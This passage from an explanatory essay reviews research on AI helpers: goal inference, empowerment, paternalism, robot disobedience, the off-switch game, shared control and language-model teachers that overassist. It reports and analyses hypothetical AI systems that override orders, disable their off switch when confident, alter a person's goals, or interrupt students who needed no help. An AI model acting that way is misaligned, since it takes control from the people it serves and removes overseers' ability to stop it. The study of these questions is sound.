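| Settles on a goal once it stands out | 14.5 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 62% |
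| Shen and colleagues' helper | 14.4 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 65% |
| *Steps the actor needs alone* | *34.0* | *37.0* | *44.9* | *43.3* | *41.2* | *40.0* | |

(The paper misprints the missing figure.)

A helper that settles on a goal early works well when there are only two possible goals. With more goals, the actor is more likely to pass close to one she doesn't want, and the helper may then settle on that goal and never switch. The helper that treated all goals as equally likely still achieved about three-quarters of the best helper's saving, so much of the benefit came from choosing useful doors rather than from knowing her goal.

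The helpers that settled on one goal also did badly when the actor was erratic. When a fifth of her moves were random, she needed 59.6 steps with either of them, 51.8 with the helper that treated all goals as equally likely, and 50.6 with Shen and colleagues' own helper. When two-fifths were random, the helper that waits for a goal to stand out did best, at 64.1 steps against 65.4. But she had needed 69.3 steps with that same helper when fewer of her moves were random, so the 64.1 may be due to chance or an error.

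These actors would all have reached their goals alone, so the tests don't show whether the helper would recognise an obstacle that an actor could never get past.

### Mistaking your own inaction for evidence

Helpers that act can also make a mistake that observers can't. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues discovered it while building CLIPS, a helper for actors who give instructions such as "Can you pass me the red key?" (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024). CLIPS assumes that the actor has in mind a joint plan for both her actions and the helper's, and infers her goal from what she does and says.

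An outsider who watches both the actor and the helper should treat the helper's actions as evidence of what the actor wants, but the helper shouldn't treat its own actions that way. Suppose the actor is equally likely to want a red gem or a blue one. She needs the helper to fetch a key for the red gem, but she can get the blue gem alone. If they were carrying out a joint plan, the helper would stand still on any given step with a probability of 0.1 for the red gem and 0.9 for the blue gem. But the helper has stood still so far because it doesn't know what she wants, so its stillness isn't evidence that she wants the blue gem.

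If the helper counts this as evidence, the probability of the red gem falls from 50% to 10% after one step and to about 1% after two. The longer the helper hesitates, the more certain it becomes that she doesn't need it. The man on the bench would make the same mistake if he decided the woman must be fine because he hadn't got up.

The correction is to leave the helper's own choices out of the likelihood:

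- Mistaken: P(goal) × the product over all steps of P(her action and the helper's action | goal)
- Correct: P(goal) × the product over all steps of P(her action | goal)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mark the helper's own actions with the *do-operator*, a symbol the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for values set from outside. The helper knows that the person's goal wasn't the reason it stood still, so it doesn't treat standing still as evidence about that goal. It still takes into account how its actions have changed the situation, and learns from how she responds.

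CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles with doors and keys, and 100 people each judged 15 of the same puzzles. On average, CLIPS gave the actor's true goal a probability of 74%, compared with 67% for the people. A version of CLIPS that ignored the actor's actions gave it 55%, and one that ignored her words gave it 31%. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can read images, gave it 29%. CLIPS also chose the right keys and doors more reliably than people did. The other helpers' plans were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long.

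In 25 simulated household tasks, such as laying a table, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 63%, compared with 37% from words alone and 25% from actions alone. This is good evidence for combining words with actions, but it doesn't show how much the correction matters, because the researchers didn't test a version of CLIPS with the mistake left in.

CLIPS can also help while the actor's goal is still uncertain. In one puzzle, the actor asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want, because the other leads to only one of them.

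### Widening her options

Sometimes a helper can do well knowing very little about the goal. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021), a helper decides whether to open a shortcut in a wall for an actor who wants one of four goals. If all four are on the far side, it should open the wall whichever one she wants. A helper that had never seen the actor before achieved about 75% of the possible improvement over leaving the wall closed. The best helpers that had watched her in other rooms achieved about 91%.

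*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) drops goal inference altogether. Its helper tries to increase the actor's *empowerment*, which measures how much she can affect what happens. In simple cases, it is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach within a set number of steps. If the woman can reach four platforms, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Opening a door to four more raises it to 3 bits. Opening a second door to the same platforms, or one too narrow for her suitcase, adds nothing.

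They tested this on a simulated person whom heavy blocks had trapped in the middle of a grid. Only the helper could move the blocks, and it didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. The table shows the results of 100 trials per helper:

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
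| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Inferring the person's goal from a good short list therefore works better than empowerment, but a bad list makes it much worse. The helpers that inferred goals failed by putting a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited next to it, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither moved again. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at this point could end the standstill, because moving the block away would give the person more options.

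Du and colleagues' measure counts every place the actor could reach, even if she would never go there. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, which depends on how the actor and the helper really behave. It adds up, over the whole attempt and with less weight on later steps, the average of

log [P(future state | her action) / P(future state)]

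If she is equally likely to turn left or right, her choice is worth 1 bit when each way leads to a different platform and 0 bits when both lead back to the same hall.

The paper proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the actor. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that she can reach every state eventually, that the helper looks far enough ahead, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee applies only to the average over those goals, so the helper may still be no use for the goal she has today.

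In grids with more blocks, the new helper did much better than Du and colleagues' version, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. The new helper also did best in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, although all its partners were simulated. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for a helper that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer what its partner wanted.

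In larger household tasks, helping without regard to the person's goal works less well. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tested a helper that did whatever would be useful for the most goals, and it sped up the work very little. The paper's own helper infers the goal but accounts for its uncertainty. If it knows that someone is laying a table but not which table, it hands her the plates instead of guessing where to put them. It also puts things back if it has fetched too many. In 40 trials with ten human players, it sped them up more than either of two simpler helpers did.

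Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. If the man holds the lift for the woman with the suitcase, someone waiting on another floor may miss a train. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a helper that learns to assist one user can leave a bystander with less control, so that whatever the bystander does leads to the same result.

More options can also be the opposite of what the actor needs. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to far fewer places on holiday. A helper that valued only their options would try to stop them from having the child. Similarly, the woman at the station can reach every platform from the main hall, but only the airport once she boards the airport train. A helper that tried to keep her options open would keep her off the train.

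Du and colleagues ran into this problem with a program that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the program gave some weight to empowerment, it steadied the craft, and 20 players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when it ignored empowerment. When it gave empowerment too much weight, it kept the craft hovering and prevented players from landing.

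## The difference between helping and overriding

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes a man who is about to walk onto a bridge that will collapse, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill argues that a passer-by may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what you want, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man is failing because he doesn't know the bridge will collapse, and the passer-by who grabs him is acting on the man's wishes.

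Now suppose the man is a doctor with a patient on the far bank. He knows the bridge is weak but thinks it will probably hold. Mill thinks that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The passer-by may warn him, but she shouldn't hold him back. If she does, she is *overriding* him, which means replacing his choice with hers.

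Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly. The last exception could cover many people who are about to fail, including a woman running for a train, so a helper could easily stretch it too far.

The threshold for stepping in doesn't distinguish the two walkers by itself, because for either one a passer-by could compare the cost of intervening, C, with the loss she expects to prevent. But the loss, L, depends on what the walker cares about. The doctor may think that reaching his patient is worth a small chance of drowning. C should also include the value to him of making the decision himself.

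### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because you believe it will be good for them. The man on the bench isn't being paternalistic when he shouts "platform 9!", because the woman with the suitcase can ignore him. He would be if, for her own good, he lied to her about the trains or held on to her suitcase.

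A *soft* paternalist thinks you may interfere only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows what he is doing. If the man at the bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him, a soft paternalist would hold him back until somebody can. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, she would let him go, even if he means to die. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

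A slightly broader form of the soft view, described in *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998), allows interference only when the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. This version would let the passer-by keep a man off the bridge after she has found out that he is delirious.

Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct people's goals or only their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls someone who corrects only plans a *weak* paternalist. She would restrain a man who is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but not one who is about to jump because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A *strong* paternalist might restrain both, because she thinks the second man's goal is mistaken.

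In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether the standard by which a person is mistaken is internal to her own point of view or comes entirely from outside it. The question is useful for a helper, who should be able to say which of the person's own aims he is serving. But Ben-Moshe's internal standard includes the person's "true" or "ideal" self, and a helper can easily imagine an ideal self who agrees with him.

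### When the actor resists

The argument for helping someone who is resisting looks simple:

1. The actor wants some goal, g.
2. Her plan will miss g.
3. The intervention makes g more likely.
4. So the intervention serves the actor.

Suppose a woman is losing a game of chess. A friend sees a winning move and starts to tell her, and she puts her hands over her ears. She wants to win, she is going to lose, and the hint would make her more likely to win. But she wants to win by her own thinking, and she can't do that once she has heard the move. With her goal described properly, the third premise is false. (Too many hints may also stop her from improving, but she could reasonably refuse them even if they didn't.)

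A climber is going up a cliff without a rope. He wants to reach the top alive, but it's doubtful that a rope would make that more likely, because he will probably reach the top anyway. Even if he were likely to fall, it wouldn't follow that giving him a rope would help him, because he also wants to climb without one and has accepted the risk. An intervention can make someone more likely to achieve one of his goals and still leave him worse off by his own standards.

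A woman gave up sugar in January, and in March she is eating a slice of cake. Her friend takes the plate away. The woman may have dropped the goal, or she may still hold it and be failing. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that her friend can't tell which from her behaviour alone.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) distinguishes a person's considered values from preferences that she acts on without thinking about those values. When a choice is important and the two conflict, it treats acting on the preference as a breakdown in her agency. If the dieter still wants to avoid sugar, her friend may therefore be serving her by taking the cake away. But a woman who has thought it over and decided that life is too short for diets would eat the same slice, so he can't tell just from seeing her eat it whether she still wants to avoid sugar. It would help if she had asked him in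 January to take cakes away from her, because he would then have her consent, although it isn't obvious that what she said in January should outweigh her protests in March.

Suppose a burglar has loaded a stolen television into his car, and the car won't start. A passer-by has jump leads. A jump start would help the burglar, who wants to drive away and will otherwise fail, but it would harm the television's owner. A helper who has recognised a goal still has to decide whether he should serve it. Mill thinks that even a private person who sees someone evidently preparing a crime may step in to prevent it.

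So the argument as it stands can't justify intervening. London and Heidari suggest stricter conditions, using an example they adapt from Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one wants to go uptown. He is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown train. His friend follows him in and drags him off by the hand. He is annoyed until she tells him it was the wrong train.

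Her action is justified, they argue, if it meets four conditions:

- She knows what he would choose if he could make an informed and considered choice by his own values.
- He doesn't know some fact that would lead him to choose it.
- In the circumstances, she can't tell him in time for him to choose it himself.
- What she does to him is no worse than what he risks if she does nothing.

She would fail the last condition if she injured him or stopped the whole train from leaving.

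The man on the bench couldn't use these conditions to justify dragging the woman with the suitcase away from platform 4, because he doesn't know where she wants to go and he can shout to her about platform 9. The climber's friends can't use them either, because the climber already knows what would happen if he fell. London and Heidari say society might reasonably prohibit climbing without safety gear, but they think a prohibition for the climbers' own good has to meet the same conditions. They expect cases that meet them to be rare.

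### Requests that defeat their own purpose

A helper can refuse a request without overriding the actor's goal. If a woman asks a helper for a particular cup to pour water into, and he knows it has a hole in the bottom, he serves her better by handing her a different one.

In *When Kids Know Better*, Martin and Olson (2013) had an experimenter ask three-year-olds for one of two similar objects to use in a task. The BPS Research Digest (2013) reports that the 19 children in the first study handed over the object she asked for on 97.4% of trials when it worked, but on only 31.6% when it was broken. When it was broken, they usually gave her the working one instead and often explained why.

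The children might have preferred objects that weren't broken. In a second study, the experimenter wanted to throw the objects away, and children gave her whichever one she asked for. In a third, she sometimes wanted a broken object for a task it could still do, such as using the cup with a hole to cut a circle out of play dough, and children gave it to her. They also warned her when she was about to use an object that wouldn't work. So they were considering what she wanted the object for.

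Older children sometimes go further and withhold something a person wants because it would harm them. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (2016), Martin, Lin and Olson had five-year-olds send a snack to Benjamin, a child they saw in a recording (girls saw a child called Simone). Benjamin asked for chocolate. In one version, his mother then reminded him that chocolate always made him sick, and he agreed that it did. Only 5 of 20 children sent him the chocolate, and the rest sent fruit snacks. In the control, his mother mentioned that he had been sick but didn't mention chocolate, and 15 of 20 sent the chocolate.

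Martin and colleagues use lighters to explain the difference between the cup and chocolate cases. If a friend who wants to light a candle points to a lighter you know is empty, you can give him another one without being strongly paternalistic. But it is strongly paternalistic to give a toy to a child who asks for a working lighter, so that he won't burn himself. The adult with the broken cup didn't know about the hole, whereas Benjamin knew that the chocolate would make him sick and had never said that he wanted to avoid it.

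When the only alternative to chocolate was carrots, the five-year-olds didn't override his request for chocolate, even though it would make him sick. They did send carrots if he asked for them. They seem to have weighed his wishes against his health, and fruit snacks let them partly serve both. Few of them could explain this. Of the 15 who withheld the chocolate, only four mentioned that it might make him sick.

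Children also expect people to serve the purpose of a request, but only if the person asking and the person being asked are on reasonable terms. Yang and Liberman, in *Children's Expectations of Paternalistic Helping* (2025), told 502 children aged 3 to 12 about a character who asks for a cup without knowing that it is broken. When the character wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children expected the owner to hand over a working cup instead. When the character only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 expected this. In a second study, the character always wanted to drink. When the character and the owner were classmates, 77 of 129 children expected the owner to give the working cup. When they were enemies, 75 of 120 expected the owner to give the broken cup, which was what the character had asked for but would not help them drink.

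### Definitions in symbols

An AI system needs a more exact definition of helping than a child does. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define it by what the helper values:

helper's reward = ρ × actor's expected reward − cost of the helper's action

The number ρ measures how much the helper cares about the actor. He helps if it is positive and hinders if it is negative. Suppose that moving a boulder would raise the actor's expected reward by 0.4 and lower the helper's own reward by 1. The helper will move it if ρ is more than 2.5.

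They used this formula to infer whether one agent was helping another. Twenty adults watched 24 scenes in which a large figure and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. At four points in each scene, they judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one. The model's answers correlated with the adults' at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. Across all four goals, the correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model that used only visual cues such as the distance between the figures.

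The formula defines helping by motive, so it also covers a helper who is mistaken about the other agent's goal. The man who carries the woman's suitcase to the wrong platform counts as helping her because he is trying to raise her expected reward. The formula also doesn't account for how the helper gets his results. In one scene, the large figure moves a boulder out of the small one's way and later pushes the small one onto the flower. If the small figure wants the flower, both actions raise its expected reward, but only moving the boulder leaves it free to go somewhere else.

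Armstrong and Mindermann say that a helper overrides a person's reward function if he puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high *regret*, which is the gap between how well she does by that reward function and how well she would have done if he had made the best choice open to him. Their mildest example is a manipulative advertisement that gets people to buy something they don't really want. Their more extreme examples are drug injections and forced brain surgery. In each case, the person's new behaviour is still judged by her original reward function, so the helper can't justify changing it by saying that she now wants the result.

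The table applies the definition to a shopper whose best possible purchase would be worth 10 to her. The numbers are illustrative, and the helper can do any of the three things listed.

| What the helper does | What she ends up with, by her own standards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 6 | 4 |
| Shows her a manipulative advertisement | 2 | 8 |
| Drugs her so that she always chooses perfectly | 10 | 0 |

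The advertisement counts as overriding her under the definition, as it should. But so does leaving her alone, because she then makes ordinary human mistakes that the helper could have prevented. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their definition has no natural zero, so a helper who fails to make someone perfectly rational is overriding her too. The drug has no regret, even though it is the most invasive option. They add that the formula doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

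A partial fix is to compare each result with what she would have got alone. Leaving her alone would then be harmless, and the advertisement would still count as overriding because it takes her from 6 to 2. But the drug would count as an improvement, from 6 to 10. A definition based only on how well she does by her own reward function cannot rule out the drug, because the objection to it is about who is making her choices.

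Armstrong and Mindermann also show how a helper who is unsure of her goal may be tempted to change it. Suppose she can score 10 on her real goal, and the helper thinks there is a 1% chance that any goal he gives her would also count as her real goal. He could give her an easy goal on which she would score 100, while her score on her real goal would fall to 9.95. His expected score would then be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.95, or about 10.85. That is more than the 10 he expects from leaving her alone, even though he is 99% sure that he is replacing what she wants.

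### When disobedience serves a fallible person

People sometimes make plans and give orders that don't serve their own goals. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot would serve someone better by ignoring such orders.

In their model, the person gives an order in each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. Suppose a woman asks a digital assistant to book one of ten trains every morning. She cares about features such as price and journey time, but she is often in a hurry and picks a train that isn't the best for her. The assistant doesn't know how much each feature matters to her, so it estimates this from all her orders so far. It then books the train that is best by its estimate, whether or not she asked for it.

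Milli and colleagues call the average benefit of this, compared with always obeying, the robot's *autonomy advantage*. They prove that if the robot has the right model of the person and uses its evidence perfectly, the advantage is never negative, and that it is always zero only if she never makes mistakes. The robot gains only when it disobeys. It can do better than her orders because her mistakes are random and tend to cancel out over many orders, so it can learn what she wants more accurately than any single order expresses it.

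In the simulations, the robot obeyed most of the person's orders at first. As it learned more, it disobeyed more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more mistakes she made, the more the robot eventually gained, but the longer it took to learn what she wanted.

The proof assumes that the robot knows which features matter. Say it knows about price and journey time, and the woman can choose from three trains:

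| Train | Price | Journey time | Room for a large suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | 60 minutes | No |
| B | £25 | 75 minutes | Yes |
| C | £30 | 90 minutes | No |

She orders B because it has room for her suitcase. The assistant has no information about luggage space, and B is halfway between A and C in both price and time. Whatever weight the assistant gives to price and time, A or C looks at least as good as B, so it treats her order as a mistake and books one of them instead. It will do the same tomorrow, however often she asks for B.

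In the simulations, robots that failed to consider some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. So it is safer for a helper to consider too many possible reasons for a person's choice than too few.

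A robot can also be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. This didn't matter for a robot that used the simplest statistical estimate, the preferences that would make her orders most probable. Assuming a different error rate scales the estimated importance of every feature by the same factor, so the best train stays the same. Being wrong about the error rate did matter for the robot that would be best in theory. The simple robot also follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice.

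Milli and colleagues used this as a warning sign. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been the first it received. If it would not have obeyed nearly all of them, it was probably missing a feature, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

All of these people were simulated, and their mistakes were random slips. Someone who makes the same mistake every morning would teach the robot that the mistake is what she wants. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if a robot serves an irrational person best by disobeying her, it serves her even better by taking control away from her.

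### Accepting being stopped

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what people ask isn't useful and may be unsafe. But machines are sometimes wrong too, so people shouldn't always accept their disobedience. People therefore need a way to stop a machine, and the machine must not prevent them from using it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a helper has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot cares only about what is good for her.

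Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 7. The robot should therefore let her stop it, because it can learn from her decision something it didn't know.

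She may make mistakes, however. In the next table, she has the same chance of deciding correctly whether the action is good or bad.

| How often she decides correctly | Expected value of acting at once | Expected value of waiting for her |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 70% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 |

The robot should wait for the person as long as she is more likely to be right than it is. If it were certain the action was good, it would have a reason to wait only if she never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and conclude that a helper defers to a person because it is uncertain what she wants and believes her choices reflect it.

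Both conditions can fail, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has little doubt that its task is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. It would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch because his judgement is limited. That reason wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

*The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. It proves that when she is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A robot whose learning method ignores uncertainty may therefore disable the switch.

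This gives a helper a weaker reason to accept refusal than most people would want, because he defers only while he thinks the other person's decision is worth having. A chess champion who is sure of the winning move would have no reason to keep quiet when the losing player covers her ears, unless he understood that she wants to find it herself. The assistant that doesn't know about luggage space would be confident that train B is a mistake, so it would see little reason to let the woman stop it, even though she would be right to. An off switch that works whatever the helper concludes is safer.

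### Sharing the controls

Helping and overriding can also happen at the same time, when a person and a program control one device together. Someone with limited use of her hands might steer a robot arm with a joystick while a program guides the arm towards whatever it thinks she wants to pick up. In a method that Dragan and Srinivasa formalised in 2012, the robot predicts what the user wants and combines her command with its own. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

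movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × helper's command

If α is 0, the user has full control, and if it is 1, the helper does. At 0.5, a command to move 10 degrees left and a command to move 30 degrees left produce a movement 20 degrees left.

The helper usually raises α as it becomes more confident about the goal. For example, it might set α to 0 when it is no more than 50% sure that she wants the cup, then raise α steadily to 1 as it becomes certain. At 75% confidence, α would be 0.5, and at 90% it would be 0.8. She therefore steers by herself while the helper is unsure, and the helper does most of the steering once her goal is clear.

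Suppose she wants the telephone on the other side of the table, but the helper is 90% sure she wants the cup. She pushes the joystick as far as it will go away from the cup. If both commands have the same maximum strength, the arm still moves towards the cup at 60% of full speed. With this rule, she can't hold the arm still once the helper is more than 75% confident. Her push should make the helper less confident, but this may take several steps, and she can't refuse its help in the meantime. A limit of 0.5 on α would guarantee that she can always stop the arm.

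The average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the user steers left around a post and the helper steers right, the average goes straight into it.

People notice how much control they have. *SoftNash* (2025) tested *virtual fixtures*, which are forces that guide a user's hand along a path, much as a ruler guides a pencil. Twelve people tried eight versions, from firm guidance to none, and rated how much they felt in control on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows five of them:

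| Guidance | Felt control | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Standard firm guidance | 2.05 | Moderate |
| Softness 1 | 3.68 | Among the lowest |
| Softness 2 | 5.39 | Among the lowest |
| Softness 8 | 6.18 | Among the highest |
| None | 6.37 | Among the highest |

People were less accurate with very soft guidance. A softness of about 2 seems to be the best compromise, because it restored most of the feeling of control while still making the task easier. Feeling in control is also different from finding a task easy, since people felt most in control with no help, when they had to work hardest.

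In *BlenDAgger* (2026), people correct a robot while it learns a task, and the robot blends their commands with its own. With blending, successful attempts took less time and people spent fewer steps correcting the robot. But the study found no clear difference in how often people succeeded, how hard they had to work, or whether they felt that the robot helped during corrections.

Some people would rather take turns with a robot than share control with it. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), participants drove a telepresence robot, which lets someone look around a distant place through its camera. They either shared control with the robot all the time or switched by hand between driving it and letting it drive itself. The two methods worked about equally well, even when participants had another task to do at the same time. Those who preferred switching often said they felt more in control,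 and those who preferred sharing said it took less effort. When performance is this similar, it makes sense to let people choose.

People's sense of control over a robot may depend more on who else is involved than on how much the robot does by itself. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. They felt less in control when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when it acted autonomously, and more in control if they could program it themselves. They cared more about keeping control when a task seemed riskier, which is also when a helper is most tempted to take over. The sample was small and mostly young women, and participants answered questions about robots rather than using them.

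### Tests for a helper

Four questions are still useful after all these cases. The table applies them to some of the interventions above:

| Intervention | Does it serve the actor's own goal? | Can the actor refuse? | Can the actor undo it? | Would the actor agree once informed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting "platform 9!" to the woman with the suitcase | Yes, if she wants the airport | Yes | Usually | Yes, if she wants the airport |
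| Dragging a friend off the wrong train | Yes | No | Yes, he can take the next one | Yes |
| Telling the chess player the winning move | No | Not after she has heard it | No | No |
| Forcing the climber to use a rope | Only one of his goals | No | Yes, he can climb again | No, he is already informed |
| Taking away the dieter's cake | Perhaps | Only if she can get it back | Yes | Perhaps |
| Drugging the shopper so that she chooses perfectly | Yes | No | Perhaps not | Probably not |

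An intervention that serves none of the actor's goals may still be right, as when someone stops a burglar, but in that case someone else's interests justify it, and it shouldn't be called help.

A person can refuse an influence only if she notices it. Some governments and companies use *nudges*, which change how people see their options without removing any. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, who can still choose cake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also counts subliminal messages about healthy food as nudges. These messages leave every option open too, but people can't refuse them because they don't know they have received them.

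If the actor can't undo what she is about to do, that can be a reason to interfere. Mill would let a man risk his life crossing a bridge but not sell himself into slavery. He argues that we normally respect people's choices so that they can go on choosing, and selling himself would end the man's ability to choose. This reasoning supports delaying someone who is about to do something permanent, since she can still do it later, but it doesn't support an intervention that is itself permanent.

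The most useful of these questions is whether the actor would agree once informed, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Helpers who are sure they are right will usually imagine the actor agreeing with them. But they can often find out by explaining themselves as soon as they have the chance. The friend on the subway platform did this when she told the man that he had been on the downtown train. If he had answered that he was going downtown after all, she would have been wrong to hold him back from the next one.

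## What too much help does to the one who is helped

The losing chess player covered her ears because she wanted to win by her own thinking. Suppose another player gladly accepts every hint and wins. She took up chess to get better at it, but after winning twenty games with a friend's moves, she may play no better than before.

She has two goals, and help with the first damages the second. She agreed to every hint, so nobody is overriding her. The damage is easy to miss because it appears only after the friend has gone home.

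### The assistance dilemma

People who design tutors constantly face this problem, which Koedinger and Aleven named the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. McLaren's *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* quotes their question of how to "balance assistance giving and withholding to achieve optimal student learning". A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but too much help deprives her of *productive struggle*, which is effort on something she can't do yet but can make progress on.

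Suppose two students each have a problem to solve today with a helper beside them, and a similar one to solve alone in tomorrow's exam. The first student nearly understands the topic and the second is lost. The numbers are illustrative:

| Student | What the helper does today | Solves today's problem | Solves tomorrow's problem | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly there | Stays silent | 70% | 80% | 1.5 |
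| Nearly there | Gives a hint | 85% | 80% | 1.65 |
| Nearly there | Shows the solution | 100% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Lost | Stays silent | 5% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Lost | Gives a hint | 10% | 15% | 0.25 |
| Lost | Shows the solution | 100% | 30% | 1.3 |

Showing the first student the solution raises her expected score by 0.3 today and lowers it by 0.4 tomorrow, so she would have done better with no help. Tomorrow's loss belongs in C, the cost of the intervention in the threshold for stepping in, but a helper who thinks only about today's problem will leave it out.

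The lost student does best on both days if she is shown the solution, because she has nothing to start from and so can't struggle productively. If the exam had ten problems instead of one, the first student would solve 8.7 in all if left alone and 5 if shown the solution, while the lost student would solve about 1 if left alone and 4 if shown the solution. So a helper who cares about the long run has to know which student he is helping, rather than simply help less.

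LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* makes the same point about the long dispute between teachers who favour direct instruction and those who favour discovery. It predicts that neither side will win, because the best amount of help depends on the purpose of the lesson and on what the student already knows.

### Language models as teachers

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle this choice. In its benchmark, INT-BENCH, one model plays a student and another a teacher. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first works through a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. The teacher has the correct solution and reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it either waits or sends a message, and it may send only one. When it does, the rest of the student's reasoning is discarded, and the student reads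 the message and continues from that point.

In the HelpNeed trial, nobody could tell whether the students who got automatic hints had needed them. Here the student's unaided attempt is already recorded, so every false alarm can be counted.

The researchers used 1,500 problems, with 500 each in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. Without help, the student solved 45.2% of the code problems, 70.4% of the mathematics problems and 14.4% of the brain teasers. The four teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and each received every problem three times.

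On average, the teachers stepped in 90% of the time, after reading 18% of the reasoning. The next table shows how often each one interrupted a student who would have got the answer right alone:

| Teacher | Code | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 13% | 26% |

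Gemini 3 Flash shows that a model can hold back in this task, at least in mathematics. GPT-5.2 hardly seemed to read the student's work before stepping in. On the code problems, it nearly always stepped in after the first 50 characters. When the researchers showed it 300 characters or a whole sentence at a time, it still stepped in after the first piece. Telling it to step in only if truly necessary made no difference.

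In the teachers' defence, a helper following the basic threshold would also have spoken, because the student was going to fail more than half the time and the teachers' instructions mentioned no penalty for speaking. But waiting carried no penalty either, and a teacher that had waited for the student's first mistake could have commented on it.

In a second condition, the teachers saw the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right before they chose whether and where to step in. They stepped in only 54% of the time, on average after 56% of the reasoning, and less than 3% of the time when the student had been right. So the models hold back when they know a student is fine, but they behave as if a student whose outcome they don't know needs help.

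### Answers fixed and answers broken

Of the messages sent without knowledge of the outcome, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the rest changed nothing. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the student model doesn't always give the same answer twice, and an early interruption makes it redo nearly the whole problem.

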